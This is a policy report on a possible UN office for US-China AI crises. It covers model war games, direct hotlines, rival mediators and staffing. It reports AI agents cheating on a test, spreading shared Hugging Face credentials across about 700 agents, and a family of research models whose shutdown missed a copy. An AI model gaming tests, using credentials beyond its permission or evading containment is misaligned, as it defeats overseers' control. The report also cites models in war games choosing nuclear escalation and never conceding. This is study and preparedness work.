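In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Players had eight options for making concessions, but no model used any of them, and at most a player reduced the level of violence.

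GPT-5.2 held back in games with no fixed end and lost all of them. When it knew the game would end on a certain turn, it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of the time. A standstill removes a deadline, so these results suggest that it might reduce escalation.

These results are not a forecast of what presidents would do, because the models had no voters or allies and no one they knew was at risk of dying. *Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, put the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices varied considerably when the scenario changed. Also in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, now long superseded, play eight imaginary countries over 14 turns, and all five tended to escalate. Both studies are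 now dated, but Payne's much stronger models, which reasoned better about their opponents, still did not back down.

Payne's games are more informative about machines as advisers. A leader who asks a model for options during a crisis may get a list that leaves out concessions.

In 2020 RAND, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which describes a war game with human players. In the game, the United States and its allies confronted China in East Asia. Players switched their weapons to autonomous settings to show resolve, and the speed of those weapons then led to unintended escalation. This was a single game, so it shows that such escalation can happen but not how often.

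In RAND's 2025 exercise *The Robot Insurgency*, participants played the American president's senior security advisers after a deadly cyberattack on Los Angeles. They did not know whether a rival state, terrorists or an AI system acting alone was responsible, and much of what they wanted to do depended on the answer. Nobody played the Chinese government, which would have been trying to answer the same question about Washington.

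*Intelligence Rising* is a longer-running game in which players represent governments and AI companies competing to build advanced AI. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions. Players often negotiated international agreements but then had trouble making them hold. The review relies on the recollections of the people who ran the sessions, and many sessions presumably had participants who were already interested in AI risk.

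The Washington think tank Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. David Edelman, one of the American participants, described it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) as a place to explore ideas that governments can disown. That makes it useful for drafting terms in advance, but it doesn't produce runs and outcomes to compare with Payne's.

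None of these games included a mediator. The Maryland experiment with students did, but it was about a border dispute, and its players knew what had happened and who had done it. So nobody has tested whether a neutral party with no leverage helps when the facts are in doubt, or whether people respond differently to a proposal from such a party than to the same proposal from their rival.

The second gap is especially noticeable in Payne's rules. Every conciliatory rung on his ladder was a concession to the opponent, and the models chose none of them. In 1962 Khrushchev could hold his ships back in response to an appeal from Thant, rather than as a concession to Kennedy. Adding a rung, "accept the mediator's standstill", would test whether that difference affects the choices of models, and perhaps later of human players.

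Adding a mediator to the simulation and playing another 21 games would be a cheap test. Because 20 of the original 21 games reached nuclear use, no more than 14 of the new games could do so for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a smaller effect would take more games, but running models costs far less than assembling former officials for a weekend. A good result would show only that mediation can work on models, which would be a reason to run the more expensive test with people.

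### What runs at machine speed and what waits for leaders

The agents in the Hugging Face attack moved quickly. Greenblatt reports that they found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. On 10 July one agent shared a set of Hugging Face credentials, and by the following afternoon about 700 agents were taking part. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers argued for six days before he announced the quarantine, and the appeal he suggested making through Thant took 15 hours to go out.

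Analysis can also be fast now. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in hours, when it would normally have expected to take days. AISI contained its incident one hour after the alarm. OpenAI's containment was patchier. The company reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and closed one more version. A government that had told its rival on 23 July that every copy was off would have had to correct itself six days later.

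The human steps of noticing, admitting and agreeing took much longer. Alarms had gone off at OpenAI in June, but somebody had to decide that they mattered. Edelman said that Chinese participants now complain, as Americans do, that the technology is moving faster than their government, and he expects international organisations to have even more trouble keeping up. That is fair, though companies were also slow at these steps in these incidents.

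A fast attack doesn't necessarily force leaders to decide fast. The intrusion at Hugging Face was over before anyone understood what had happened. A government in that position would be deciding whether to retaliate, and its leaders could choose to take a week. Leaders have less time when the system is still doing damage, when commanders or machines already have permission to respond, as in RAND's 2020 game, or when they believe they will lose the contest by waiting. The ship episode belonged to the second group, because an operation was already under way.

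An official in New York can do almost nothing about a running system or an automatic response. The operator's engineers and the two militaries have to deal with those, using arrangements made beforehand. The official's chance to help comes afterwards, in the days when the victim is angry and the operator does not know what its systems did. A denial or an all-clear given then may be sincere but wrong. The official would do better to ask each side for narrower statements, such as which systems it has checked and up to what hour, and to persuade both to hold off until the results of the next check come in.

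## Direct channels, rival mediators and the standing of the UN in 2026

In the days after an AI incident, a UN official could help only if both governments wanted the help. The behaviour of Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 suggests that great powers may not want it.

### The hotline of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It was a teleprinter circuit that ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. The planners preferred text to voice because it gave leaders time to think and translators time to get the words right. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver every message promptly to its leader, but the leader had no duty to reply.

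The United States and the Soviet Union went on preparing for crises through agreements with each other, and neither tried to build up the Secretary-General's office. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, in 1972 they agreed on rules for encounters between their navies, and in 1987 they agreed to open risk reduction centres in both capitals. Pérez de Cuéllar set up a small early-warning office at the UN in 1987, but Boutros-Ghali closed it five years later.

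The strongest objection to a neutral office for AI crises is that the two governments gave the mediator no role in any of the safeguards they added after the Cuban missile crisis. They had just seen him at work and had every reason to fear another such crisis.

Both governments backed Thant for a full term a month after the crisis, so they weren't rejecting him personally. A teleprinter is much easier to agree on than an international office that would hold secrets and might side with the rival. Even with a direct line, they sometimes needed a third party. In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, threatened to act alone and send troops to Egypt to enforce a ceasefire, and Washington raised the alert level of its forces, including nuclear ones. The two governments were in constant touch, but neither would accept the other's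 soldiers in Egypt. The next day the Security Council created a UN force and barred the permanent members from supplying troops. Waldheim moved soldiers from Cyprus, and the first reached Cairo on 26 October.

### The US-China agreement of September 2026

The White House announced its agreement with China late on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit, and Beijing published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In both versions, the two countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and announced that both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese government's English text uses "AI". The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in one version and "in November 2026" in the other.

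The agreement grew out of eight hours of talks in New York on 20 September between He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, links the talks to CNN's report two days earlier about the false intelligence on a Chinese ship. The dates fit, but neither government has confirmed the connection.

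It is unclear what would trigger an alert. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Washington had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but that the White House had not defined an incident. The day after the talks, Bessent mentioned runaway agents and non-state actors as risks the two sides should discuss, according to the Hong Kong business daily 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. According to Huxiu, the two sides had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious enough, or whether one side may set the threshold alone. The Huxiu piece is thinly sourced, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what notice each side would give.

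Staffing is just as vague. Bessent leads for the United States. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and at what level, China's foreign ministry referred the reporter to the department in charge (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that nobody had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

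The two governments also agreed in September to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An AI system that got into a military network would concern both groups of officials, and finance ministries are an unusual place to handle such an emergency.

Neither government has published any duty to reply, though China may want one. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account tied to China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators who said that there had been too little time in September and that the details would wait for November. The account listed those details as which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do about a side that failed to report. Rules on these points would go well beyond anything Washington has proposed in public.

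The US-China AI dialogue due in November doesn't seem to have taken place. On 10 November Bessent predicted that the Shenzhen summit the following week would advance it and that the two sides would exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The official account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more communication about its security risks and for keeping it under human control. Five days later, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a session or a working channel. Either could exist in private, but secrecy would be of little use for a channel meant to reassure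 people.

American and Chinese officials held an earlier government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it never had a second meeting, which is a discouraging precedent.

Bessent did report one new understanding between Trump and Xi, telling CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement would not have stopped the ship episode, because people were involved at every stage and believed a false report.

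The table compares the AI channel with the 1963 hotline and the UN's directory of cyber contacts, a list of officials governments can reach after a serious cyber incident.

| | Hotline, 1963 | US-China AI channel, 2026 | UN cyber directory, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who uses it | Heads of government | Unpublished; Treasury leads for Washington | Diplomatic and technical contacts |
| Trigger | An emergency, as either side judges | Undefined "incidents" | Serious cyber incidents, as each state judges |
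| Duty to deliver messages | Yes, promptly, to the leader | None published | None |
| Duty to reply | None | None published | None |
| Testing | Hourly | None announced | Every six months |

### The case for keeping it between two governments

On a direct line between two governments, two duty officers can act without consulting anyone else, and each government can admit things about its own networks that it would never tell the UN, which has 193 members. A narrow agenda also keeps other disputes out of the talks. Greer said that controls on chip exports were not up for discussion in September, according to Huxiu. On 8 September American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's output to copy its abilities, but Beijing still sent its negotiators.

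The strongest precedent is the 1972 US-Soviet naval agreement. Its rules covered signals, distances and mock attacks. Naval officers reviewed it every year, and it survived the worst periods of the late Cold War. A broader agreement that also dealt with where the two navies could sail would probably have collapsed.

The Trump administration may accept only a bilateral arrangement. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. If an official tried to bring the UN into the channel now, the two powers could lose it.

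Chinese officials have often not answered American calls during crises. The line between the two presidents opened in 1998. A year later American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in what Washington called a mistake, and President Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton for a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan, and the American ambassador spent about twelve hours looking for an official who would talk to him. Kurt Campbell, the White House's senior Asia official, complained in 2021 that the hotline had "rung in an empty room". In August 2022 China cancelled several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

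American and Chinese officials draw different lessons from this. Many Americans want more lines and more practice in using them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for making a habit of talking before one happens. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, also promotes CATALINK, a proposed global crisis communications system. Chinese strategists have tended to answer that a reliable hotline makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, so silence is useful. A Chinese official may also have to wait for the leadership to agree on a position before picking up the telephone, and more practice would do little to change that.

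The seat-belt argument is weaker for AI because a runaway agent could hit either country, so Beijing gains less by keeping Washington nervous. China's interest in reporting deadlines suggests that some officials there agree. But a suspected AI attack would be much more like the Belgrade bombing. The injured government would be angry and want the other side to worry, and it might refuse calls during the very days when a false denial could become a lasting grievance.

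Unanswered calls between governments do not by themselves show that a mediator is needed, since the Hainan dispute ended after eleven days without one. Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for landing without permission, and each government interpreted the letter for its own public. The two sides could save face without help because the crew were safe on the ground and neither government had to decide that week whether to fight.

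### Where a direct line runs out

A government can use a direct line to convey only what it knows and what its rival is prepared to believe. In the first days after the Hugging Face attack, Washington could not have told Beijing the truth. Bessent has since insisted that OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack and that AI companies must answer for what they build. Holding companies responsible is sensible, but it gives their lawyers a reason to respond slowly and cautiously when the Treasury needs an answer.

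Third countries complicate a crisis further. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. If a Chinese company rented such chips in Malaysia and its AI agent broke into an American hospital network, the data centre's owner would have the logs, Malaysian law would govern them, and the company's managers would be in Shenzhen. Washington might ask Malaysia to hand over the logs while Beijing asked it to keep them from the Americans. If a neutral custodian held a copy for both governments, Malaysia could cooperate without choosing a side.

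Freely downloadable models could leave the two governments even less to ask of each other. According to Huxiu, Chinese models now handle about three times as much traffic as American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. If somebody in another country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American bank, Beijing may not know about the attack and may have no way to switch the model off. The two governments could still use their direct line to agree that neither was behind the attack, if Washington was willing to trust Beijing's denial.

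These gaps are mostly in evidence and access, so a person who only carried messages would not fill them. The 1973 case is a better guide. The superpowers settled the terms directly with each other but needed the UN to put people on the ground whom both could tolerate.

### Who else could carry the messages

The UN would compete with other mediators, of which the Vatican has the best record of moving quickly. In December 1978 Argentina was about to go to war with Chile over three islands in the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America, and Pope John Paul II had an envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samorè, in Buenos Aires within days. By 8 January 1979 both governments had asked the Pope to mediate and promised not to use force. They did not reach a settlement until 1984, after Argentina's military government had fallen. Both countries were Catholic, which gave the Pope an authority that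 he lacks in Beijing. The Holy See also has diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of the People's Republic, and the present Pope, Leo XIV, is American, so China could easily justify refusing him.

Switzerland has carried messages faster than any UN official did in the Cold War cases. It has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. In January 2020, hours after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Washington sent a message through the Swiss embassy in Tehran warning Iran not to escalate. The two governments kept exchanging messages this way while their public threats grew more severe, and after firing missiles at an Iraqi base used by American troops, Iran sent word through the Swiss that its retaliation was over. The Swiss needed an encrypted fax machine and an ambassador with access to Iranian officials. But they were standing in for missing embassies,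 and Washington and Beijing have embassies in each other's capitals. Governments can also stop accepting Switzerland as neutral. After it joined European sanctions on Russia in 2022, Moscow refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests there.

Singapore would be a good place to hold talks because it is on good terms with both powers and has hosted high-level meetings before. Xi met Taiwan's president there in 2015, and Trump met Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, there in 2018. In 2025 it brought together AI researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere to agree on research priorities for AI safety, so it also has technical people whom both sides know. It would be a poor choice to judge an accusation, however, because it lets American warships use its naval base and, as a small trading state, has a great deal to lose if it announces a finding that either power dislikes.

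Unofficial dialogues bring in people who know the technology. In 1967 two French scientists from the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both Cold War blocs discussed nuclear weapons, carried messages between Washington and Hanoi with Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. One of them, Raymond Aubrac, had known Ho Chi Minh for twenty years and could visit him in person. The attempt failed within months, partly because American aircraft bombed Hanoi shortly before the two men were due back. Similar dialogues on AI include the Brookings and Tsinghua talks and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which leading Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI systems in 2024. Participants can explain to their own governments how a rival's engineers are probably thinking, but they can't make commitments on their behalf, and in a crisis their governments may order them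 to stop talking to the other side.

Pakistan, which borders Iran and was on good terms with Trump, brokered the April 2026 ceasefire in the war between the United States and Iran. The Secretary-General played no comparable part. The parties chose a state that had something to offer each of them, as they had when Algeria mediated successfully in Tehran 45 years earlier.

On this record, governments that want a message delivered will usually find a state to do it. The UN has an advantage when the job requires the cooperation of many states, or on-site staff from countries outside the dispute.

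### The Black Sea grain deal

The 2022 grain deal shows the UN at its most useful in recent years. Russia's invasion had trapped more than 20 million tonnes of Ukrainian grain in port. Guterres proposed a shipping corridor to the Russian and Ukrainian presidents in late April, and the parties signed on 22 July, about three months later. Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa the next day, but the first ship still left on 1 August.

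Turkey, which controls the straits, supplied the leverage and the venue for the Black Sea grain deal. In a second agreement, the UN promised to help Russian food and fertiliser reach world markets, which Ukraine would not have done. Rebeca Grynspan, now the leading candidate to succeed Guterres, negotiated that agreement. In Istanbul, inspectors from Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the UN boarded ships together to check for weapons. The corridor carried nearly 33 million tonnes in a year.

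At the end of October 2022 Russia suspended its part in the grain deal after a drone attack on its fleet. The UN, Turkey and Ukraine kept ships moving anyway, and Russia came back within four days. It left for good in July 2023, complaining that its own exports had not benefited as promised. Western sanctions exempted food and fertiliser, but banks, insurers and shipping companies stayed away for fear of breaking the sanctions. The UN had promised to help with these exports, but private companies in other countries could refuse to handle them.

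An AI agreement would have the same weakness. A Secretary-General might persuade two governments to accept a pause or an inspection, and then depend on a frontier developer, a cloud provider and their insurers to carry it out. The grain deal lasted as long as it did because Turkey, which took part in the daily inspections, could also call Vladimir Putin. The UN would need a similar partner, but no state on good terms with both Washington and Beijing has comparable influence with them.

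### The powers' positions on the UN and AI

The United States has opposed giving the UN authority over AI since Trump returned to office. It has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reported. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the forty members of a new scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach.

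China takes the opposite position in public. Its foreign ministry said in September that the UN should have the central role in AI governance and that China would keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Beijing gives up little by supporting the UN while Washington is blocking it, and its support wins friends among developing countries. China has also proposed a separate world AI organisation based in Shanghai, which suggests it doesn't want to leave everything to New York. Its general preference for the UN doesn't show whether it would let a UN official see the logs of a Chinese laboratory, and in 1965 it told Thant, through Algeria, to keep out of Vietnam.

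The disagreement creates a problem for any mediator. If the General Assembly created an AI office despite a US vote against it, Washington could treat the office as China's project from the first day. Hammarskjöld faced the reverse problem in 1954 and dealt with it by leaving the Assembly's resolution out of his talks in Peking.

The UN's existing AI institutions would not help much in a crisis. The scientific panel reviews existing research and reports once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, brings governments together for a few days and ends with a summary by its chairs. Both deal only with civilian uses of AI. The panel may help indirectly, since its American and Chinese members will get to know each other, and an office looking for engineers acceptable to both sides could start with the panel's members.

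The cyber directory is more relevant, though much less known. All UN members agreed to create it, more than a hundred states have named contacts for it, and the Secretariat regularly checks that the contacts respond. It gives the UN a small, tested technical role in emergencies between states, and Washington accepted that role. Adding AI incidents to it would need no new institution. However, the directory only lists contacts, and a state can still choose not to respond.

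The UN is also short of money. The General Assembly cut the regular budget for 2026 by about 7% and abolished some 2,900 posts. In January Guterres warned governments that the organisation could run out of cash by July, largely because the United States, which is supposed to pay 22% of that budget, owed more than $2 billion. The United States is unlikely to pay for a team of AI investigators while it is withholding its dues. Other governments could easily fund a small team, but the office would then depend on them, and Washington would notice which governments were paying.

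### The vacancy

The Security Council had still not chosen Guterres's successor on 4 December 2026. In its latest straw poll, only one permanent member opposed Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates who entered late, down from three on 20 November, according to ABC News. She had eight votes in favour, one too few to win. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, said that most diplomats were now concentrating on her and Grynspan, but that he was less confident than before of a deal by Christmas.

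Rafael Grossi of the IAEA did worse, with seven votes for and eight against, three of them from permanent members. Of the candidates, he has the most experience of getting inspectors into places where two armies dispute the facts. The ballots are secret, so the three may object to something other than his inspection work. But inspectors make enemies, and a government that expects to face an inquiry one day has little reason to promote the person who would lead it.

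A late choice would have precedents. In 1971 the Council settled on Waldheim on 21 December. In 1981 China vetoed a third term for Waldheim sixteen times, and the United States kept blocking his rival, Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. Both men stood aside, and the Council picked Pérez de Cuéllar on 11 December.

If the deadlock continues into January, officials may extend Guterres's term instead of relying on a caretaker, an option they are already considering, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). An extension would at least keep someone both presidents know. An acting chief need not be powerless either, since Thant was only acting Secretary-General when he wrote to Kennedy and Khrushchev. But Washington and Moscow had agreed on Thant, though this took more than six weeks after Hammarskjöld's death. An under-secretary-general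 who took over because the Council had failed to agree on anyone would lack such backing from Washington and Beijing.

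## The mandate, staff and access an office for AI crises would need

Whoever is UN secretary-general in January could set up part of an office for AI crises without anyone's approval. But the most useful part, a way to find out what AI companies know, would need the United States and China to agree.

The table lists what such an office would need. "Shown" means that an international body has already done much the same thing in a dispute between governments. "Inferred" means that past cases point to it but nobody has tried it between rival states. "Untested" means there is no close precedent.

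| What the office needs | Status | Nearest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom to offer help without a vote | Shown | Thant in 1962 |
| A desk staffed day and night | Shown | The IAEA's emergency centre |
| Tested contacts in governments | Shown | The UN cyber directory |
| Experts and laboratories chosen beforehand | Shown | Flight 007 tapes, Syrian samples |
| Experts from both rivals examining the same evidence | Shown | Paris, 1993 |
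| A ban on enforcing decisions or naming culprits | Inferred | The Congo, Syria |
| Duty contacts at frontier developers | Inferred | Hugging Face and OpenAI, 2026 |
| Power to stop developers deleting logs | Inferred | Police cooperation on cybercrime |
| Tests of the AI model at the developer's site | Inferred | METR's visits to OpenAI |
| A standstill covering AI systems | Untested | Ships in 1962, loosely |
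| Inspection of a training run | Untested | None |

### Who could start it and who could stop it

| Basis | Who can trigger it | Who can block it | What it gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Secretary-General's existing powers | The Secretary-General alone | Nobody can stop an offer, but either rival can ignore it | Calls, proposals, a small desk |
| General Assembly resolution | A majority or two-thirds of states voting | No single state, though a rival can refuse to cooperate | A lasting mandate and a budget |
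| US-China agreement naming the office | Whatever the text allows, perhaps either government | Either government, at any time | Access to companies |
| Emergency platform | The Secretary-General, under the 2023 proposal | Governments dropped the standing authority in 2024 | A meeting of states, agencies and companies |

The quickest way to set up the office would be under the Secretary-General's existing powers. He or she can call both leaders, publish a proposal and move staff to a new desk. In April 2022, as food and energy prices soared, Guterres set up a Global Crisis Response Group himself, and the General Assembly welcomed it a month later, according to the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). But the Secretary-General cannot compel companies such as OpenAI or Z.ai to respond.

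A General Assembly resolution would give the office a written mandate. If the Assembly treated this as an important question of peace and security, the resolution would need two-thirds of the votes cast, which is not hard to get on AI. The best model is the 1987 resolution on chemical weapons investigations, though it did not speed up inspectors' access to Syria. The United States would probably vote against a similar resolution on AI, and American companies would hold much of the evidence in the most likely crises.

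Only the two governments can order their own developers to cooperate. They wouldn't need a treaty, because the rules for the incident channel could include a sentence letting either side ask a named office for a technical check. Kennedy and Khrushchev made a bargain of this sort in 1962, and it collapsed because they had not asked Castro. An AI agreement would therefore also need the consent of countries that host the data centres. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that he opposed global regulation of AI. A check that a government has to request is not regulation, but his officials might disagree.

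*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body modelled on the two countries' military maritime talks, which began in 1998 and have survived several suspensions. The body would agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards, with subgroups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity. The two countries would do all of this themselves. If they added a neutral investigator, the incident reviews would be the best place for one, and both governments would probably accept an investigator more easily than a mediator.

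The emergency platform was Guterres's idea. In 2023 he asked the Assembly for standing authority to bring governments, UN agencies, companies and experts together after a "complex global shock", which he said could include large-scale disruption in cyberspace. The Secretary-General would have had to consult the president of the Assembly, the president of the Security Council where appropriate, and the national authorities concerned, but would not have needed their approval. Staff would have come on loan from a roster.

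Even in that form, the platform would have suited an AI crisis badly. The United Nations defined a complex global shock as one that severely disrupts life for a significant share of the world's people, and a dispute between two governments over a cyberattack might not meet that definition until it led to war. The proposal also ruled out a permanent body, so nobody would have been on duty in the first hours of a crisis.

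Governments then weakened the proposal. The Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted in September 2024, only asks the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to such shocks "within existing authorities". By mid-2025 this had produced no mechanism that a Secretary-General could activate quickly. The United Nations' *Action 54(a)* lists an internal task team and a short paper, with consultations to follow at the end of that year.

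The best course is probably to open a small desk under existing authority, call its work good offices, and negotiate the access clause with Washington and Beijing separately. A General Assembly mandate would be worth seeking only if Washington would at least abstain. Either way, the mandate should bar the office from enforcing anything or naming culprits. Hammarskjöld lost Moscow's support by carrying out a mandate in the Congo, and Russia ended the body that blamed Syria for using sarin.

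### Texts and drills prepared in advance

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, start from a gloomy premise. They think Washington and Beijing can't agree on binding AI rules now, and that only a crisis will change this. They therefore recommend steps that governments and companies can take beforehand:

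- Governments should draft agreements in advance, in modules they can combine to fit the crisis, and agree on red lines that would activate them.
- AI safety institutes such as Britain's should get formal crisis duties and the money to carry them out. Governments should define emergency powers and what triggers them.
- Developers should build in shutdown switches, and "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when it starts to produce dangerous output.
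- Technical experts from allied countries should form rapid-response teams, and officials should set up back-channels.
- Companies should share more information with governments, and all of them should practise in exercises.
- Middle powers such as Singapore, Switzerland and Qatar should offer neutral venues, and could share forensic facilities with countries that lack them.

Drafting in advance is the most useful of these for a mediator. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an American-led amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases, which was ready for years before governments were willing to adopt it in 2016. The office could keep a standstill text ready in the same way, with blanks for the systems, the starting hour and the length. In 1962, Kennedy's much simpler request took fifteen hours to leave New York.

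The rapid-response teams would be less help. Wilkinson and colleagues think they would be easiest to form among countries that already share intelligence, such as the "Five Eyes" group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That might work for a failure that hit only those countries. But the Chinese government would not let such a team examine a port in Shanghai, so an office for US-China crises would have to choose its experts differently.

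In a comparison of the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19, crises led to lasting cooperation when they harmed the major powers alike and nobody seriously disputed the facts. The pandemic met neither condition, partly because governments argued about where the virus came from. A suspected AI attack on one country wouldn't meet them either, which is a good argument for involving neutral investigators early, before each public has settled on its own story.

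Wilkinson and colleagues expect consensus-based forums to be too slow for an emergency. But they suggest that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies write its own protocols for cross-border AI incidents, which it could do without a treaty.

The UN already tests the contacts in its cyber directory. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* reported that the UN planned a simulation exercise for them in early 2025. A study of other organisations' contact lists by UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, found that a few secretariats send "ping" messages to time how long each contact takes to reply. It also recommended chasing governments for updates. An AI desk could do the same with its contacts at AI developers.

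Some governments would object to another channel. At a United Nations meeting on cyber security, Vanuatu's delegate asked for coherence among existing channels, including the directory, a round-the-clock network under the UN's cybercrime convention and direct contacts between national response teams. The objection is fair, especially from a small state that has to staff its end of each channel. The UN could add AI contacts to the directory and put the desk inside its Operations and Crisis Centre in New York, which already works day and night.

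### Who would sit at the desk

The desk needs four people on duty at all hours: a diplomat whom officials in both capitals already know, an incident investigator who can read network logs, a model evaluator who can test how an AI system behaves, and a Chinese-English interpreter. A week has 168 hours and a person works about 35 of them, so each post takes five people and the desk needs twenty.

A desk with four posts staffed around the clock needs 24 people. Somebody who takes 30 days of leave, ten public holidays and ten days for sickness and training works about 210 seven-hour days, or 1,470 hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so each post takes six people. Twenty staff would be too few, because five people per post supply 175 hours a week, only seven more than the 168 hours in a week, to cover all leave and illness. If each person costs $250,000 a year, the desk costs $6 million, which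 is under 0.2% of the UN's regular budget.

A cheaper desk would keep only the diplomat and the investigator on shifts, which takes twelve people, and have three evaluators and three interpreters on call. Interpreters on shift would mostly translate text anyway. A long live call needs at least two interpreters, because simultaneous interpreters swap about every half hour.

A desk this size could start an investigation but not finish one. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts, or about 72 per person for each day on site. The office would also need a roster of outside experts already under contract.

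The diplomats would be the hardest staff to replace. Zhou agreed to see Hammarskjöld because of who he was and the office he held, and a stranger with a good text might not have got the meeting. The head of the desk should probably keep the post when the Secretary-General changes, since the UN may have a caretaker Secretary-General in January.

Recruiting from the rival states brings risks that the UN and Interpol have already faced. In 1953 Secretary-General Trygve Lie let the FBI work inside the UN building while it checked the loyalty of American staff. In 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet physicist on the UN staff, for spying. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of Interpol, on a visit home. An official whose family lives in Beijing or Washington may find it hard to keep a promise to take no instructions.

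An office without Americans or Chinese would be short of expertise, though, and neither government would have anyone inside whose judgement it trusted. A compromise could follow the 1993 inquiry into flight 007, in which experts from both rivals worked alongside ICAO's team. An AI desk could recruit its permanent staff mostly from other countries and bring in one American and one Chinese expert for each investigation, giving both the same files.

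The UN can't match the salaries frontier developers pay, so it would have to borrow some evaluators from safety institutes. Hammarskjöld's limit of about a third on short-term staff would allow eight on a desk of 24. Borrowing staff from the developers would be worse, because an investigator who expects to return to a company has a reason to go easy on it.

The UN has no security clearance that either rival power would accept. Governments can still share secrets with international officials, but they may restrict what the officials can do with them. In 2008 the IAEA had intelligence from member states about suspected Iranian weapons research, but it was not free to give Iran copies of much of it. Iran called the documents forgeries, and the agency could not settle the dispute by showing them.

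The office should also assume that both governments are reading its messages. Clare Short, a former British minister, said in 2004 that she had seen transcripts of conversations Kofi Annan had as Secretary-General. It is safest for the office to hold very little that a spy would want. It can keep hashes of logs instead of the logs themselves, and send questions to the companies instead of collecting their data.

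### What developers would have to hand over

Developers would be more likely to agree if the demands were small at first and grew over the following days:

- Within an hour, the developer's duty contact stops the automatic deletion of logs and saves a copy of each model version then running. Nothing leaves the building.
- Within six hours, the developer searches its records for details that the victim has supplied, such as stolen credentials, server names and times, and reports any match.
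- Within two days, if there is a match, investigators read the relevant transcripts and run the saved model on the developer's own machines.
- Interviews and questions about training come later.

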